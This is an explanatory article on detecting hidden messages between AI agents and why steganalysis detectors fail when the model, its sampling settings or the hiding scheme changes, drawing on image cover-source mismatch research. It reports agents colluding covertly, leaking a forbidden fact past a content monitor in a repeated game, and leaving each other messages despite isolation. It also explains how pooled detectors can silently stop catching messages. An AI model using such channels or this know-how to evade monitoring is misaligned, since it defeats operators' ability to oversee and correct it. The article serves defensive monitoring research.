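# Detecting covert messages between AI agents when the source model changes

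## Hidden messages in text and how a detector looks for them

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside ordinary-looking data, such as a photograph or a letter, so that people who inspect the data do not notice the message. Encryption makes a message unreadable but does not hide that it exists. Steganalysis is the practice of detecting hidden messages, without necessarily reading them. Most of the research has dealt with images, but it is now relevant to AI as well. Companies run language models as agents, programs that plan, use tools and write to one another, and an operator who reads those exchanges would like to know whether they contain hidden messages.

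A monitor trained to spot hidden messages in one language model's text may stop working when the operator switches to a newer model or changes the old one's sampling settings. Image researchers have faced this problem for about twenty years, and their detectors often fail. Whether text detectors fail in the same way depends on what they measure.

### The prisoners and the warden

Researchers usually explain the problem with a story that the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons published in 1984. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but only through the warden, who reads every letter and stops the correspondence if anything looks suspicious. So they have to hide the plan in letters that seem to be about something else. Anderson recounted in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* (1996) that Simmons was thinking of sensors that the United States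 and the Soviet Union wanted to place in each other's nuclear facilities. The sensors were to transmit the number of missiles, for example, but not their location, and both sides had to study how the other's equipment might secretly transmit the forbidden information.

The prisoner who writes is the sender, the other is the receiver, and the warden is whoever monitors the channel. A letter with no hidden message is a cover, and a letter that carries one is a stego text. The hidden message is the payload, which researchers measure in bits. The prisoners normally share a secret key. By convention, the warden knows their general method but not the key, so a scheme that relies on keeping the method secret does not count as secure.

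Wardens can also rewrite messages, in which case they are called active. Anderson tells of an American postal censor in the Second World War who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the reply came back, "is father dead or deceased?" A detector is a passive warden, because it only reads messages and raises an alarm.

A passive warden without the key looks for hidden messages by checking whether the prisoners' letters differ from what he believes innocent letters look like in bulk. Hiding a message changes the statistics of the covers. This change is called the embedding shift, and this kind of detector measures it, so the detector is only as good as its model of innocent text. Anderson noted early on that the warden's work depends on "his having a model of the source", and that the danger for the prisoners is that his model may be better than theirs.

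When a language model writes the text, the cover source is everything that shapes text with no hidden message: the model, its version, its prompt, its task, and the rules for picking words.

### How a language model picks its words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has score z_i, its probability is

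p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature, a number that the operator sets. Software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and the model starts again on the longer text.

In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a toy case in which a customer-support agent has four possible next tokens, each standing for an action, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The first five columns below give their probabilities at three temperatures. The last column applies a second common setting, top-p, with p at 0.9. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the others and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

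| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask to clarify | Deny request | Kept at top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | first two |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | first three |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | first three |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely option, and a high one spreads it out. With top-p at 0.9, the agent chooses the third option, asking for clarification, about one time in seven at a temperature of 1 and never at 0.5. The model and its scores are the same in both cases, but a detector that had learned what innocent text looks like at 0.5 would repeatedly find an "impossible" token in innocent text generated at 1.

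Operators change these settings. According to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, finding a good temperature usually takes ad hoc experimentation for each application. Two deployments of the same model may therefore be different cover sources.

### How one word can carry one bit

Writers sometimes have a choice between two wordings that work equally well. Anderson's example is "is able" and "can". If the sender and receiver have agreed that one wording stands for 0 and the other for 1, a sentence containing either one carries one bit. The sentence still reads normally, so a monitor who reads for meaning will find nothing wrong with it.

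A warden can detect hidden messages by counting word choices. Suppose a model normally writes "can" 80 times in 100 and "is able" 20 times. A well-encrypted payload looks like a series of coin flips, so a careless sender who chooses between the two according to the payload's bits will write "is able" about 50 times in 100, where the warden expects 20, give or take about 4. An alarm set at 35 would almost never flag innocent text or miss this sender. The warden can't detect the sender from a single sentence, because innocent text contains "is able" too. Anderson concluded more generally that the more text the warden collects, the better he can estimate its statistics, and the more slowly the prisoners must leak information to stay safe.

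If the operator switches to a model that uses the two wordings equally often when no message is hidden, the alarm at 35 goes off on nearly every innocent batch. Relearning the threshold does not help, at least for this pair of wordings, because the careless sender's coin flips now produce the same split as innocent text, so the embedding shift is zero. Researchers call a difference between the source used to build a detector and the source it is applied to "cover-source mismatch", or source mismatch for short.

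*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a move from editing an existing text, which leaves little room for a payload, to having a language model generate the stego text from a prompt. The payload then steers choices that the model would otherwise make at random. The warden has no original text to compare with, and "cover" comes to mean text that the model might have written without a hidden message. Some of these schemes are distribution-preserving, meaning that the stego text has the same statistics as the model's ordinary output.

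Yan and colleagues count 148 hiding methods and 60 detection methods, and find that most of the generative hiding methods adapt to large language models, while most of the detectors do not yet. Detectors are usually tested on film reviews, tweets and news, which differ greatly from the status reports, code comments and tool requests that agents send each other. A good score on those benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on agent traffic, even if the source model has not changed.

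### Messages to another agent, and notes to oneself

In AI, "steganography" refers to two different concerns. The first is the prisoners' problem, in which one agent hides a message for another. The second is encoded reasoning, which involves a single model. Many current models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it to check what the model is doing. Reasoning is encoded when the chain of thought helps the model in ways a reader of the text cannot see. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) treats the two concerns as related but distinct.

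The difference matters a good deal for detection. Two agents need a shared convention and may be different models with different habits, while a model that reads its own working is both sender and receiver, so it has no partner to agree with. The source of the covers matters more. For messages between agents, an operator can at least try to collect innocent text, for instance by running the same model on the same tasks with no second agent to write to and nothing worth hiding. The operator still has to trust that the sample really is innocent.

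For encoded reasoning, Anwar and colleagues argue that the procedure is circular, because collecting a sample of benign reasoning requires knowing which reasoning is benign, and nobody can yet tell. They add that normal reasoning varies a lot between models and training procedures, so a sample from one model may not serve for another. This makes encoded reasoning the worst case of the changed-source problem, since there is no trustworthy sample of covers even before the source changes. Strange wording does not prove that reasoning is encoded, since it can be a harmless by-product of training.

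### Counting a detector's mistakes

Most detectors give each text a score, higher for more suspicious, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. For example, five covers might score 5, 12, 20, 31 and 64, and five stego texts 28, 55, 70, 83 and 91. The two groups overlap, as they nearly always do, so any threshold will miss some stego texts, flag some covers, or both.

| Threshold | Covers flagged | False-alarm rate | Stego texts missed | Miss rate |
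|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 50 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 65 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent texts that the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share of stego texts that it fails to flag. Moving the threshold lowers one rate but raises the other.

Researchers often compare detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random stego text scores higher than a random cover. Five stego texts and five covers make 25 pairs. The stego text at 28 scores higher than three of the covers, the one at 55 scores higher than four, and the other three score higher than all five. The stego text therefore has the higher score in 22 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.88. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect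 detector gives 1.

AUROC is convenient, but it can badly mislead an operator who is about to change models. Suppose the new model's style adds 40 points to every score, for covers and stego texts alike. The order of the ten texts doesn't change, so the AUROC is still 0.88. But with the alarm still set at 50, four of the five covers now exceed it, and the false-alarm rate rises from 20% to 80%. The detector separates the two groups as well as before, but it is useless until the operator resets the threshold. A mismatch can also scramble the order of the scores, which lowers the AUROC and can't be fixed with a new threshold. A paper that reports only AUROC cannot show whether scores have shifted together, as in the first case.

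An operator whose agents send 100,000 innocent messages a day gets 1,000 false alarms a day at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the traffic also contains ten stego texts and the detector catches all ten, about 99% of its alarms are still false. Such an operator needs to know the detector's miss rate at very low false-alarm rates. AUROC doesn't show this, because it also averages in results from many thresholds that nobody would use.

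### What AI agents have done so far

Detecting hidden messages is worth much effort only if AI agents can hide them and have a reason to. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) gave an early systematic account of this risk. It defines secret collusion as agents coordinating against their designer's rules through channels that look innocuous. Suppose an agent's objective combines a main goal with a penalty for getting caught in forbidden coordination. If coordination helps with the goal and concealment avoids the penalty, then concealed coordination scores higher than either honest work or open collusion. The agent doesn't need to wish to deceive, since training towards a badly specified objective could be enough. Motwani and colleagues found that the models of the time had limited ability at steganography, though GPT-4 was clearly better than its predecessors.

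*Steganography in Large Language Models* reports experiments that partly support the argument about training. In them, hidden collusion arose indirectly, from optimisation pressure. The researchers designed their set-ups to elicit collusion, so the results show that it can arise this way, but not how often it does in ordinary training.

In 2025, evidence on how well language models could hide messages in text was patchy. *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* reports preliminary experiments in which proprietary models were asked to hide short messages. Their accuracy was 65% at best, with 24 bits of content (about five random letters). Most of the messages went undetected. Open models trained for the task reached 60% accuracy with 4 bits.

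Encoded reasoning looked harder still in early 2026, because it requires a model to compute an intermediate result and, in the same step, work it into a text about something else. *NEST* (2026) tested 34 models, from older generations to the frontier of the time, and found that the best managed only the simplest forms, in toy counting tasks. It concluded that agents did not yet need monitoring for steganography, but that developers should keep testing because the ability was improving. That advice is a poor guide to what two newer agents can do together, since it is based on prompted behaviour in a single model and on models from before February 2026.

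In July 2026, during internal security evaluations at OpenAI, agents that the company had meant to keep apart found ways to leave each other messages on shared infrastructure (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that this involved roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Investigators could read the messages once they had found them, so this was not steganography in the strict sense, but it shows that agents can communicate even when nobody has given them a way to do so. OpenAI also found that serious cases of unauthorised communication became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved.

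The result closest to the prisoners' problem comes from *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, September 2026), which had pairs of agents play a repeated game. One agent knew a confidential fact with four possible values and had orders not to disclose it. The other did well only if it acted on that fact. A monitor screened every message. Nobody gave the agents a code, and their only feedback was each round's outcome. After 60 rounds, pairs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agents transmitted the fact with 98.8% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing, and the monitor had approved all of the final messages.

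Results varied widely among the other senders, with Sol always as the receiver. GPT-5.6 Terra reached 96.2%, and GPT-5.6 Luna stayed near chance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in three games out of ten, while the monitor rejected nearly all of Claude Sonnet 5's final messages. The game rewards the leak that the instructions forbid, and its four values limit each message to two bits. These figures therefore measure what agents can do under a direct incentive, not how often deployed agents do it.

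As a control, Dineen and colleagues gave the same final messages to a Sol receiver with no memory of the earlier rounds, and its accuracy fell to about 26%. Much of the code therefore depended on the history that the original pair had built up. A detector trained on one pair's messages might well meet a different code in the next pair. This is a second kind of mismatch, called scheme mismatch, in which the hiding method a detector meets in use differs from the one it was built on. The monitor in these games also judged content, one message at a time. A statistical detector pools many messages and compares them with innocent text from the same source, so its chances against such a channel are a separate question and depend on having the right innocent text for comparison.

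## How a change of source breaks image detectors

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, and a sender can hide a message in it by raising or lowering some of those numbers by one. JPEG, the most common format, divides a picture into small blocks and stores each one as a set of coefficients, rounded to save space, so in a JPEG file the sender alters the coefficients instead. The changes are invisible to the eye, but a detector looks for the statistical traces they leave. For example, small random changes make neighbouring pixels slightly less alike.

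Cameras and photo software also affect how alike neighbouring pixels are, often by much more than a hidden message does. In *Cover-source mismatch in steganalysis*, a review of 102 papers, Mallet, Beneš and Cogranne (2024) argue that this sets steganalysis apart from most other uses of machine learning. A program that looks for tumours in medical scans also becomes less accurate when a hospital buys a new scanner, but a tumour is a large pattern and remains visible. The trace of a hidden message is so weak that a change of equipment can obscure it.

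### Why the boundary ends up in the wrong place

Each image can be treated as a point whose coordinates are the detector's measurements. Covers from one source form a cloud of points. Embedding messages in them shifts the cloud a short distance. Training a detector means drawing a boundary between the original cloud and the shifted one.

Covers from a second source form another cloud, which may be much further from the first than embedding a message moves an image. The training data contains no information about where that cloud is. If it lies on the stego side of the boundary, the detector flags many innocent images. If it lies far back on the cover side, hiding a message doesn't move an image across the boundary, so the detector misses it. Both errors can occur even if hiding a message has the same effect in both sources. Researchers often assume that a given hiding method moves covers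 in roughly the same direction whatever their source, which they call the shift hypothesis.

For images, Mallet and colleagues define a cover source as all the steps that produce the file, from taking the picture to saving it, including their order and settings. Two pictures from one camera come from different sources if somebody sharpened only one of them. They separate source mismatch from the harm it does, because the harm also depends on the detector. They illustrate this with two detectors that separate covers from stego images equally well on the training source, so tests on that source alone give no reason to prefer either. On a second source, one detector still works and the other flags innocent images. On a third, both fail.

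### A worked example, with one text and with many

A numerical example shows the same mechanism in a text detector. Suppose the detector's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Covers from source A average 0, and stego texts from A average 1. The operator accepts a 5% false-alarm rate on A, which puts the threshold at 1.645. The operator then switches to source B, whose covers average 0.5, so the change of source has moved the scores half as far as a hidden message would.

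On single texts the damage is modest. The false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 13%. But the detector wasn't much use on single texts anyway, since it catches only 26% of the stego texts from A. The obvious improvement is to average the scores of many texts by the same agent, which researchers call pooling. If the texts are independent, the average of n scores has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so the operator can lower the threshold to 1.645/√n and keep the false-alarm rate on A at 5%. For texts whose mean score is m, the share of batches that exceed this threshold is

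1 − Φ(1.645 − m√n)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Setting m to 1 gives the detection rate on A, and setting it to 0.5 gives the false-alarm rate on B.

| Texts per batch | Threshold | Stego batches from A caught | Innocent batches from B flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.645 | 26% | 13% |
| 4 | 0.822 | 64% | 26% |
| 25 | 0.329 | 99.96% | 80% |
| 100 | 0.164 | over 99.99% | 99.96% |

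With 25 texts per batch, the detector almost always catches messages from A, but it also flags four out of five innocent batches from B. Pooling magnifies any consistent difference in the scores, whether a message or a new model caused it. The magnified difference grows with √n, so a smaller mismatch causes just as many false alarms once batches are large enough. If covers from B had an average of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the false-alarm rate would be 13% in batches of 25 and 80% in batches of 625. A busy group of agents can write 625 messages in a day. Mallet and colleagues likewise describe pooled detection as particularly sensitive to mismatch.

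A change of source can also make the detector miss messages. If covers from B average −1 and hiding a message still adds 1, stego texts from B average 0, the same as covers from A. The detector flags 5% of these stego texts, and pooling doesn't help because the formula gives 5% for every batch size when m is 0. False alarms almost disappear, with the detector flagging about 0.4% of single covers from B and practically no batches of 25.

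This second failure seems the more dangerous one to me as a matter of operations, and it is easy to see why.

An operator notices many false alarms within hours, but when a detector stops raising alarms, it looks as if no one is sending covert messages. To discover the problem, the operator would have to plant stego texts written by the new model and check whether the detector catches them.

In both versions of the example, all the scores shift together, so a new threshold would make the detector work again. But image detectors often fail in ways that changing the threshold can't fix.

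### Measuring the loss: regret

Image researchers usually measure a detector's error as the average of its false-alarm rate and its miss rate, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Mallet and colleagues write ε_XY for the error of a detector trained on source X and tested on source Y, and use it to define three quantities.

The intrinsic difficulty of Y is ε_YY, the error of a matched detector, which had training data from Y itself. Some sources are simply better places to hide a message, and their intrinsic difficulty is high. The inconsistency is ε_XY, the error of the mismatched detector. Regret is the difference between them:

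regret = ε_XY − ε_YY

It measures how much the operator loses on Y by using a detector built for X. (Older papers often use "inconsistency" for this difference.) The review gives a made-up example with two sources:

| | Tested on X | Tested on Y |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on X | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Trained on Y | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The highest error in the table is 0.38, for the detector trained on X and tested on Y. But Y is a hard source, and even a matched detector has an error of 0.35 there, so the regret is only 0.03. The detector trained on Y and tested on X has a lower error, 0.33, but a matched detector has an error of 0.20 on X, so the regret is 0.13. Regret is therefore over four times as high when a detector is moved from Y to X as when it is moved from X to Y. The difference is larger as a share of the matched error, about 65% against 9%.

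An operator who only watches how a detector's error changes can easily misjudge whether to retrain it. The error of the detector trained on X rises by 0.18 when it moves to Y, but 0.15 of that is because Y is harder for any detector of this kind, so retraining would recover only 0.03. The error of the detector trained on Y falls from 0.35 to 0.33 when it moves to X, so the operator might see no need to retrain it, although retraining would bring the error down to 0.20.

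The asymmetry also makes it hard to predict the loss from the distance between two sources, which would avoid training any detectors. Ordinary distances are the same in both directions, so they can't match a loss that depends on direction. Some statistical divergences do depend on direction, but the best-known one, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, requires that both sources can produce the same objects. Mallet and colleagues consider this line of work to be at an early stage. For now, the dependable way to find the regret is to train a detector on each source and compare them, which requires labelled examples from the new source.

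### From the BOSS contest to controlled experiments

Researchers noticed in the mid-2000s that detectors performed differently on different collections of images. A public contest in 2010, BOSS (Break Our Steganographic System), made the problem hard to ignore. The organisers prepared the training images from raw camera files with a single script, but the test set also included images from a different source, which the camera had already compressed as JPEGs. Every competitor's detector did much worse on those images.

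The contest didn't show what caused the drop. Giboulot, Bas and colleagues point out in *The Cover Source Mismatch Problem in Deep-Learning Steganalysis* (2022) that the added images came from a camera that was absent from the training set and had also been JPEG-compressed twice. Accounts of the contest tend to mention the camera but not the compression. Finding out which matters requires varying one step while holding the rest fixed.

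In *Steganalysis into the Wild*, Giboulot, Cogranne and Bas (2018) examined when two sets of covers behave like one source, meaning that detectors perform comparably on both. They concluded that the processing of the raw file matters more than the sensor or the camera settings. Changing the processing software or the JPEG compression could greatly raise or lower a detector's performance, while changing the camera model had a minor effect.

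A change of camera can have a large effect on detection. In a broader study, *Effects and Solutions of Cover-Source Mismatch in Image Steganalysis*, Giboulot, Cogranne and colleagues (2020) tested several hiding methods and several sets of measurements. In one case, changing the camera raised the error from 15% to the level of random guessing, while other combinations of cameras and detectors lost almost nothing. Even with matched detectors, the error varied by nearly 10 percentage points between camera models. A claim that detectors still work after a change of camera therefore means little without the names of the cameras.

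The same study compared three programs for converting raw files, using images that differed only in random noise. The correlation between two JPEG coefficients was nearly opposite from one program to another. A detector that had learned this correlation from one program's output would therefore have it nearly backwards for another's.

### Which steps do the most damage

Mallet and colleagues combined the results of five studies to compare the causes, which they sorted into six groups. They divided each regret by the matched error so that experiments with different detectors would be roughly comparable. JPEG compression did the most damage, and later steps in producing an image generally did more than earlier ones.

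| Step, in the usual order | What varies | What the review reports |
|---|---|---|
| Content | smooth or textured scenes | detectors trained on textured scenes transfer better to smooth ones than the reverse |
| Device | camera, light sensitivity, exposure | moderate effect of light sensitivity, small effect of aperture and exposure time |
| Colour | how software fills in missing colours | usually less than filtering or resizing |
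| Filtering | sharpening, blurring, noise removal | strong |
| Resizing | cropping or rescaling | strong for rescaling; cropping leaves pixel statistics intact |
| JPEG | quality setting, repeated compression, software | strongest |

The pattern probably arises because late steps rewrite the fine detail left by earlier ones, and detectors measure fine detail. If the pattern held for text, the rules for sampling tokens would be an obvious possible cause of detector errors, since they are applied last. This is a guess based on images, and Mallet and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to other media.

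The ranking is also rough. Ratios become large when the matched error is small, so one study with very low error rates makes the colour step look worse in the combined figures than it otherwise would. Most experiments also vary one step at a time, although steps interact. For example, rescaling an image changes how much a later sharpening filter matters.

Even a software update can be enough. Beneš, Hofer and Böhme, in *The Effect of the JPEG Implementation on the Cover-Source Mismatch Error* (2022), compared two versions of libjpeg, a standard library for reading and writing JPEG files. They used 10,000 colour images from 24 cameras, hid messages in copies of them, and trained detectors on 7,500 of the resulting pairs. The sender and the detector each used one of the two versions. When only the sender's version changed, the error hardly moved. The trouble came when the detector used one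 version in training and the other in operation, to decompress the images and take its measurements:

| Version in training | Version in operation | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 31% | 30% | 30% |
| 7 | 6b | 31% | 70% | 50% |
| 6b | 6b | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| 6b | 7 | 44% | 13% | 29% |

In the second row, the detector dropped to chance because its miss rate more than doubled. The harm in the last row does not show up in the regret, the usual measure. The average error is 29%, against 30% for a detector trained on version 7, so the regret is about −1 point. But the false-alarm rate is 44%, against 31% for the matched detector, which is a serious deterioration for an operator whose traffic is almost all innocent.

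Beneš and colleagues chose these two versions because earlier work had found that their outputs differ most, so the experiment shows that the effect exists but not how common it is. Operators can at least avoid the effect, since they control the detector's software.

### Whether deep networks solved the problem

Most early studies used detectors built on thousands of hand-designed measurements. Deep neural networks, which learn their own measurements from the images, then did very well in two contests called ALASKA, whose organisers had deliberately mixed many cameras and kinds of processing. In their 2022 paper, Giboulot and colleagues tested whether this success meant that source mismatch no longer mattered much, using EfficientNet-b3, a leading network for the task.

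Each of their datasets contained 10,000 greyscale JPEG covers and 10,000 stego counterparts, with 70% for training and the rest for testing. They hid every message with J-UNIWARD, which concentrates its changes where they distort the picture least, at a payload of 0.3 bits per coefficient. They trained a network on each dataset and tested it on all the others.

The first comparison was between five cameras, with the processing software fixed. The regrets ranged from 1 to 28 percentage points and were nearly always above 5. The Nikon D610 had the cleanest images and the lowest matched error, 1.6%, but it was a poor training source. A network trained on its images had an error of 22.1% on images from a Lumix DMC-GM1, compared with 6.0% for a network trained on Lumix images. Training on the Lumix and testing on the Nikon gave a regret of only 1.1 points. Perhaps a network trained only on nearly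 noiseless covers treats ordinary camera noise as a sign of a message.

The cameras also used different ISO settings, which control light sensitivity and affect noise. To isolate the effect of ISO, the researchers used photographs that a single Leica M9 had taken of the same scenes at different settings. The regret reached 9.7 points. In one comparison it was −1.8, meaning the mismatched network beat the matched one, so differences of a point or two probably don't mean much.

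Processing did far more harm. A camera sensor records only one colour at each pixel, and software estimates the other two from the surrounding pixels, a step called demosaicking. The following errors are for a Canon EOS 500D with the same scenes and the same ISO setting throughout, processed with three demosaicking methods:

| Trained on | Tested on Amaze | Tested on bilinear | Tested on PPG |
|---|---|---|---|
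| Amaze | 16.8% | 34.2% | 28.5% |
| Bilinear | 50.0% | 0.1% | 49.5% |
| PPG | 47.7% | 30.1% | 1.5% |

A detector can do very well on one source and still fail on another. The network trained on bilinear images was almost perfect on its own source but no better than chance on the other two. A network trained on PPG images had an error of just 1.5% on that source, so the hidden messages were easy to find for a network trained on the right source.

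These error rates are also optimistic, because Giboulot and colleagues calculated each one at whichever threshold worked best on the test images. A real operator couldn't choose that threshold without labelled examples. Under that rule, the earlier worked example would show no regret, since its scores only move up or down together. The mismatch must have affected the Canon networks more seriously, by scrambling their scores so that no single threshold could separate covers from stego images.

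Changing the strength of a filter tended to do less damage than replacing it with a different kind of processing, but not always. On the Nikon, switching between soft and hard sharpening lowered detector performance by at most 1.4 points, while on the Canon, switching from hard to soft noise removal lowered it by 30.6. The drop also depended on the camera. Switching from bilinear to PPG processing lowered performance by 48 points on the Canon and 12.8 on the Nikon.

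In a last experiment, the researchers separated smooth scenes from heavily textured ones and found that subject matter affects detection, but less than processing does. With the camera and the processing fixed, this extreme difference in subject matter led to regrets of up to 12.5 points. Changing the processing of textured images led to regrets of up to 31.6 points.

The study covers one network and one hiding method, so other networks might do somewhat better. It still shows that learned measurements alone do not make detectors unaffected by a change of source. Networks trained on a mixture of sources did much better, which makes varied training data one of the main remedies. The ALASKA results are consistent with this, because the contestants had varied training data.

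### When the hiding method changes instead

In all of these experiments, the innocent images changed and the hiding method stayed the same. In scheme mismatch, the innocent images stay the same, and Mallet and colleagues list two known causes: a different hiding method and a different payload. In the picture of clouds and boundaries, a different method moves the covers in another direction, possibly along the boundary instead of across it. A smaller payload moves them a shorter distance in the same direction.

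Suppose the sender in the worked example halves the payload, and that this halves the embedding shift. Stego texts from source A now average a score of 0.5, and the detector catches 13% of them instead of 26%. Covers from source B also average 0.5. The detector's scores therefore can't be used to distinguish a cautious sender using the old model from an honest agent using a new one, even with more texts.

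The false-alarm rate can help distinguish scheme mismatch from source mismatch. Scheme mismatch doesn't change innocent texts, so with a fixed threshold it affects only the miss rate. Source mismatch can affect both rates. If an operator runs the detector on texts known to be innocent and the false-alarm rate has changed, the cause is source mismatch. An unchanged rate doesn't rule out source mismatch, however, because a new source can also change how far a message moves the scores, as in the first section's example of a model that uses "can" and "is able" equally often.

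Pooling adds further uncertainty, because a sender with many texts can choose how to divide the payload among them. Putting everything into a single text produces a different pattern from spreading it evenly, and the warden doesn't know which to expect. Some researchers have studied senders who choose the division that is hardest to detect, which makes mismatch a strategic choice in a game between sender and warden.

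When an operator replaces the model behind a group of agents, both kinds of mismatch may occur together. The new model writes different innocent text, and the agents may also settle on a different code, as the pairs in Dineen and colleagues' game could. Image researchers have mostly studied the two mismatches separately, but Mallet and colleagues note evidence that they interact. Adding the separate losses may therefore give the wrong total.

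## What makes up the source when a language model writes the text

Text from a language model goes through a series of steps, and each step affects which words appear and how often. The table lists the steps in roughly the order they occur.

| Step | What can differ | Usual effect on the words |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | size, design, training data | sets the basic vocabulary and habits |
| Fine-tuning and version | training as a chat assistant, later updates | changes favourite words, punctuation and style of reasoning |
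| Quantisation | number of bits that store each of the model's internal values | slightly changes every token's probability |
| System prompt and task | the operator's standing instructions, the subject, the genre | changes tone, grammar and subject words |
| Conversation history | all earlier messages | draws the wording towards what came before |
| Repetition penalty | how strongly the software discourages tokens already used | makes words more varied |
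| Temperature | how widely probability spreads | low values repeat common words, high values bring in rare ones |
| Top-p | how many unlikely tokens the software discards | low values remove rare words |
| Later editing | people, programs or other models that revise the text | replaces some of the words that earlier steps produced |

The repetition penalty acts on tokens' scores, and a penalty that looks mild can change word choice a lot. In the common version, the software divides a token's score by the penalty if the score is positive and the token has already appeared. Suppose two tokens have scores of 12 and 10, which at a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 88% and 12%. If the first has already appeared and the penalty is 1.2, its score falls to 10 and the two become equally likely.

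The penalty also makes the source depend on the conversation history, because it affects more tokens as an exchange gets longer. An agent's fiftieth message may come from a somewhat different source than its first, even if nobody has changed the settings.

### Detectors of AI-written text as a parallel

Researchers have measured many of these steps for detectors that tell machine-written text from human writing. Some are classifiers trained on examples of both, often built on RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. Others need no training examples and rely on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 14 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 14 equally likely tokens. Human writing usually has a higher perplexity than machine text, so these detectors flag text that is too predictable. Two well-known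 examples, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, also adjust for how predictable a passage should be.

In AI-text detection, human writing corresponds to the covers and machine text to the stego texts. Replacing the model changes only the machine text, so the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold stays the same. In hidden-message detection, the innocent texts also come from the model, so replacing it can change the false-alarm rate too. Studies of AI-text detectors therefore provide a lot of evidence about misses after a change of model but very little about false alarms.

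Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, showed how uneven these detectors were. They generated over six million texts with 11 models in eight genres, using four combinations of sampling settings and 11 kinds of later edit, and ran 12 detectors on them. The models are old by now, but few later benchmarks vary so many steps at once. These are the shares of unedited machine texts that three of the detectors caught at a false-alarm rate of 5%:

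| Detector | GPT-2 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on GPT-2 | 96% | 54% | 34% | 48% | 61% |
| Binoculars | 69% | 99.6% | 92% | 62% | 92% |
| GPTZero (commercial) | 39% | 99% | 97% | 29% | 96% |

The RoBERTa detector did best on the model whose text it was trained on. The last two columns compare a base model with the chat assistant made from it, so they show the effect of fine-tuning. GPTZero caught more than three times as many texts from the assistant as from the base model, possibly because the assistant's text differed more from human writing. In *RAID*, chat training lowered the perplexity of Mistral's text from 7.7 to 4.3, while human writing scored 9.1. *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World* (2024) also found GPTZero much weaker on models without chat training, and suggested that its makers had fitted it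 too closely to chat models.

Comparisons between model families in the table are less controlled because only the open models offered a repetition penalty. The figures for GPT-2 and Mistral therefore include texts written with one, while those for ChatGPT and GPT-4 don't.

*RAID* also left out models that third parties had fine-tuned. *DACTYL* (2025) criticises this and cites evidence that such models evade existing detectors relatively easily. This omission matters for agents because a company may well fine-tune a model on its own documents.

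### Changing the model

The most thorough test of model updates is *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026). The researchers had each of 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts that a scientific journal had published before ChatGPT existed, using the same prompts throughout. They then trained RoBERTa detectors on various sets of versions and set every threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts.

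Matched detectors caught a median of 99.9% of the rewrites. When a detector had seen only earlier versions from the same company, it still caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 versions that had a predecessor. The other two were disasters:

| Version | Matched detector | Detector trained on earlier versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100.0% | 26.6% |
| Muse-Glimmer (Meta) | 97.4% | 3.8% |

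The false-alarm rate is about 1% in every case, so the regret is half the difference between the columns. It is about 37 points for GPT-5 and 47 for Muse-Glimmer, close to the worst results for image detectors.

A detector's age was a poor guide to whether it still worked. One trained only on Qwen2.5, from September 2024, caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8, from August 2026, while one trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any GPT version since GPT-5. Knowing which company made the model didn't help much either. A detector trained on the November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3, which came out the same month. Updating a detector for newer models also made it miss rewrites by older ones. Detectors trained on any of the three GPT-5.6 models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites.

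Vocabulary explains much of this pattern. Nakajima and Mizuno compared the word frequencies of each pair of versions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for no words in common. Across all 253 pairs, the rank correlation between this divergence and the detection rate was −0.85. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were also the two versions furthest from their nearest predecessors. A simple detector that used only which words occurred, with no neural network, failed on the same two versions, with detection rates of 4.4% and 1.8%.

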